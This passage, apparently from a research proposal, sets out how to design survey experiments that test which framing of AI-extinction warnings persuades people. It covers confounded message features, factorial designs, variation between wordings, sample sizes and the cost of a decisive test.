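If a test changes several things at once, even a huge sample of real people can't show which change made the difference. For example, "AI could kill you and your family within ten years" and "AI could rob humanity of its long-term future" name different victims, but the first also gives a time frame, makes a near disaster sound more certain, and is easier to picture. If the first persuades more people, any of these differences could be the reason.

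Readers fill in what a message leaves out, so removing the date from the first sentence wouldn't solve the problem. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) warn that changing one detail of a scenario can change what people believe about the rest of it. Someone who reads that their family will die may assume the disaster is near and likely, while someone who reads about lost generations may imagine it happening in 2500.

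Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the same date and probability in both messages, then asking readers when they pictured the disaster and how likely they thought it was. If the answers still differ between the messages, the wording has changed readers' beliefs about timing or likelihood as well as about who would be harmed.

Researchers can also vary each feature separately. A message could mention people alive today or later generations, a disaster within 10 years or within 40, a 1% or a 10% chance, and a plain or a vivid description. These four choices make 16 versions. To measure the average effect of changing the victims, researchers would compare all eight versions about people alive today with all eight about later generations. A total of 3,140 people, or about 196 per version, would therefore be enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 for each feature. Testing whether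 one feature works better in combination with another would take many more people.

### A test that could settle the argument

A decisive test would compare the two framings with each other and with a control text on another subject. The two warnings would have the same date, probability, length and explanation of the testing law, and only the passage about the victims would differ.

Researchers would have to define the framings by their content rather than by how people react to them, as O'Keefe has argued for persuasion research generally. If researchers label a warning "frightening" because it frightened people, they learn little from finding that frightening warnings cause fear.

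Each framing would also need several wordings, because one sentence may be better written than another. Suppose the effects of different wordings of the same framing vary by 0.05 standard deviations. With one wording of each framing, differences in wording alone would typically create a gap of about 0.07, and adding more people wouldn't reduce it. With ten wordings of each, the typical gap would fall to about 0.02. Researchers would then need about 2,600 people per framing to detect a difference of 0.1 between the framings, instead of the 1,570 needed if wording had no effect.

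To make the test fair, supporters of each framing could write its ten wordings and check that the other side's wordings contain no extra facts or promises. Both sides could also agree in advance on what result would count as a win.

Participants would first say whether they supported the law, then get the chance to write to their legislator. Researchers would count the letters actually sent. Measuring this outcome requires the most people. A test needs about 5,300 people per group to detect a rise from 3% to 4% in the share who write, even if wording makes no difference.

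A month later, researchers would ask everyone about the law again. If half of the 5,300 people in each group replied, the remaining 2,650 would be just enough to find out whether a difference of 0.1 had lasted. Paying all 15,900 people in the three groups $1.50 each for the first survey would cost about $24,000, although a sample that reliably kept out AI programs would cost more.
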